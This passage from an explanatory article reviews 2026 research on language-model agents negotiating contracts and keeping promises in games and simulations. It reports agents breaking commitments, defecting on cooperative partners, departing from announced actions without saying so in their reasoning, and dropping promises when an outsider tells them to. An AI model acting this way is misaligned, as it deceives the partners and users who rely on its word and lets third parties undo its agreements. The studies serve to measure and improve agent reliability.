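But the agents needed four squares covered, two each, so they still had to arrange about 1.4 more through ordinary promises. They agreed on 1.4 further arrangements per game with tile contracts, but only 0.7 with natural-language contracts. They apparently treated an incomplete agreement as if it settled everything. When agents declined to trade after signing a natural-language contract, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for tile contracts.

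The wording may not be the only cause, because with a tile contract both agents also saw a short list of the agreed squares and had to confirm it, while with a natural-language contract they had only the conversation to refer to. A written summary, even in ordinary language, might have shown them what was missing.

The harm was larger when agents could swap chips on the spot and so didn't need to trust each other. In that version, on boards where each agent needed the other, the joint reward was 0.93 without a contract and 0.64 with a natural-language one.

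### Who gained on unequal boards

On boards where only Blue needed help, tile contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent. Red's average reward did not rise significantly, although Red held the stronger position.

Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points and Blue is one red chip short. If Red gives Blue that chip, Red loses 5 points and Blue's score rises from 0 to 75. If Blue supplies the chip for one of Red's moves in return, both get 70, so Red gains nothing over finishing alone. On these boards, 49 per cent of the tile contracts were equal exchanges of this kind. To gain from a contract, Red has to get Blue to supply chips for more squares than Red does for Blue, and Red may also have to change its route to cross blue squares. Both agents scored more than they could have alone on only 6 per cent of these boards.

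Points contracts make it easier to drive a hard bargain. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, they promised points to only one of the agents. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red secured a net 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't. Red also made the first offer, which seems to help, because Red secured about 60 per cent of the negotiated points even on boards where neither agent was stronger.

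### When a promise-breaker meets a partner that mostly complies

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-30B on boards where each needed the other. Without contracts, GPT-4.1 kept 40 of its 65 promises and Qwen kept 6 of 133. Each row of the table gives one model's average score, combining games in which it made the first offer with games in which it didn't.

| | With GPT-4.1, no contract | With Qwen, no contract | With GPT-4.1, tile contract | With Qwen, tile contract |
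| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-4.1** | 60.9 | 1.6 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 29.8 | 5.8 | 56.2 | 50.0 |

In the evolutionary models, false committers do well against honest partners and badly against each other, and Qwen's scores follow the same pattern. Tile contracts raised the mixed pair's total from about 31 to 107, and Qwen itself gained from being unable to cheat.

Contracts were less useful to a pair that already kept most of its promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 81 of its 109 promises to Haiku. GPT-4.1 scored about 70 and Haiku 62. With tile contracts, both scored about 60, so their scores were more equal but their total was lower.

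### Contracts and promises that nobody enforces

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, removed enforcement. Agents playing a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract, then carry it out over several weeks while prices change, food spoils and some deliveries go missing. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of simulations, and making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't stop them. Telling the agents not to defect, or describing institutional incentives against it, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned significantly less.

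Uncertainty made it harder for agents to agree on a good contract. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated a contract that benefited both sides. Agents added clauses for possible problems only when the researchers prompted them to.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public announcement of what they would do and then let them choose in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. Shi and colleagues expect models to break their own promises too, but people often feel less bound by promises that someone else made for them. Some departures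 also left the group no worse off, for example when an agent volunteered for a task nobody else had offered to do.

How often a model breaks its commitments also depends heavily on the game and the round. In the repeated games in *When Agents Lie* (2026), GPT agents broke 97 per cent of their commitments in the first round of a public goods game and 5 per cent in the tenth. When agents split a restaurant bill equally, which gave each an incentive to order expensive meals, GPT agents broke 97 per cent of their commitments on average and Claude agents broke 27 per cent.

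Penalties may not prevent every kind of failure. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes an exchange in which Claude proposed cooperating and then defected while its partner cooperated. A penalty might have deterred that defection. In another exchange, Claude called mutual defection cooperation, so it may have misunderstood the game. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise things they have no means of doing. A penalty could discourage such promises but couldn't help the agents keep them.

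Language models are also unreliable at judging who can release them from a promise. In Schelling's account, that right belongs to the recipient. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had released them, while larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone told them to. An outsider could therefore undo an agreement between two such agents by sending a message. Stating the rule explicitly corrected this deference to outsiders.

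### Newer models, unfamiliar partners and other instructions

The scores in CoopEval and CT-Bench are for earlier generations of models, since newer models from the same companies have overtaken GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. By September 2026, Fu and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's latest model. Greater capability may not be enough to solve these problems, since the GPT-5.6 models were among the worst at saving the bank.

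Most of the CT-Bench games and all the bank simulations used copies of a single model. Copies tend to negotiate the same way and make the same mistakes, which could make agreement easier or harder. Self-play can also hide how much a reliable agent loses to a less reliable partner, as Haiku's results show. Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models, but they left agents designed or trained for a particular strategic purpose to future work.

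The instructions probably explain some of the broken promises. Wyse and colleagues told each model that it was a selfish agent who cared only about its own score, and Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their points. This makes the experiments a demanding test of contracts, because the agents were given no reason to cooperate except their own gain. The experiments don't show how often the same models would break a promise made on behalf of a user who had simply asked for a good deal.
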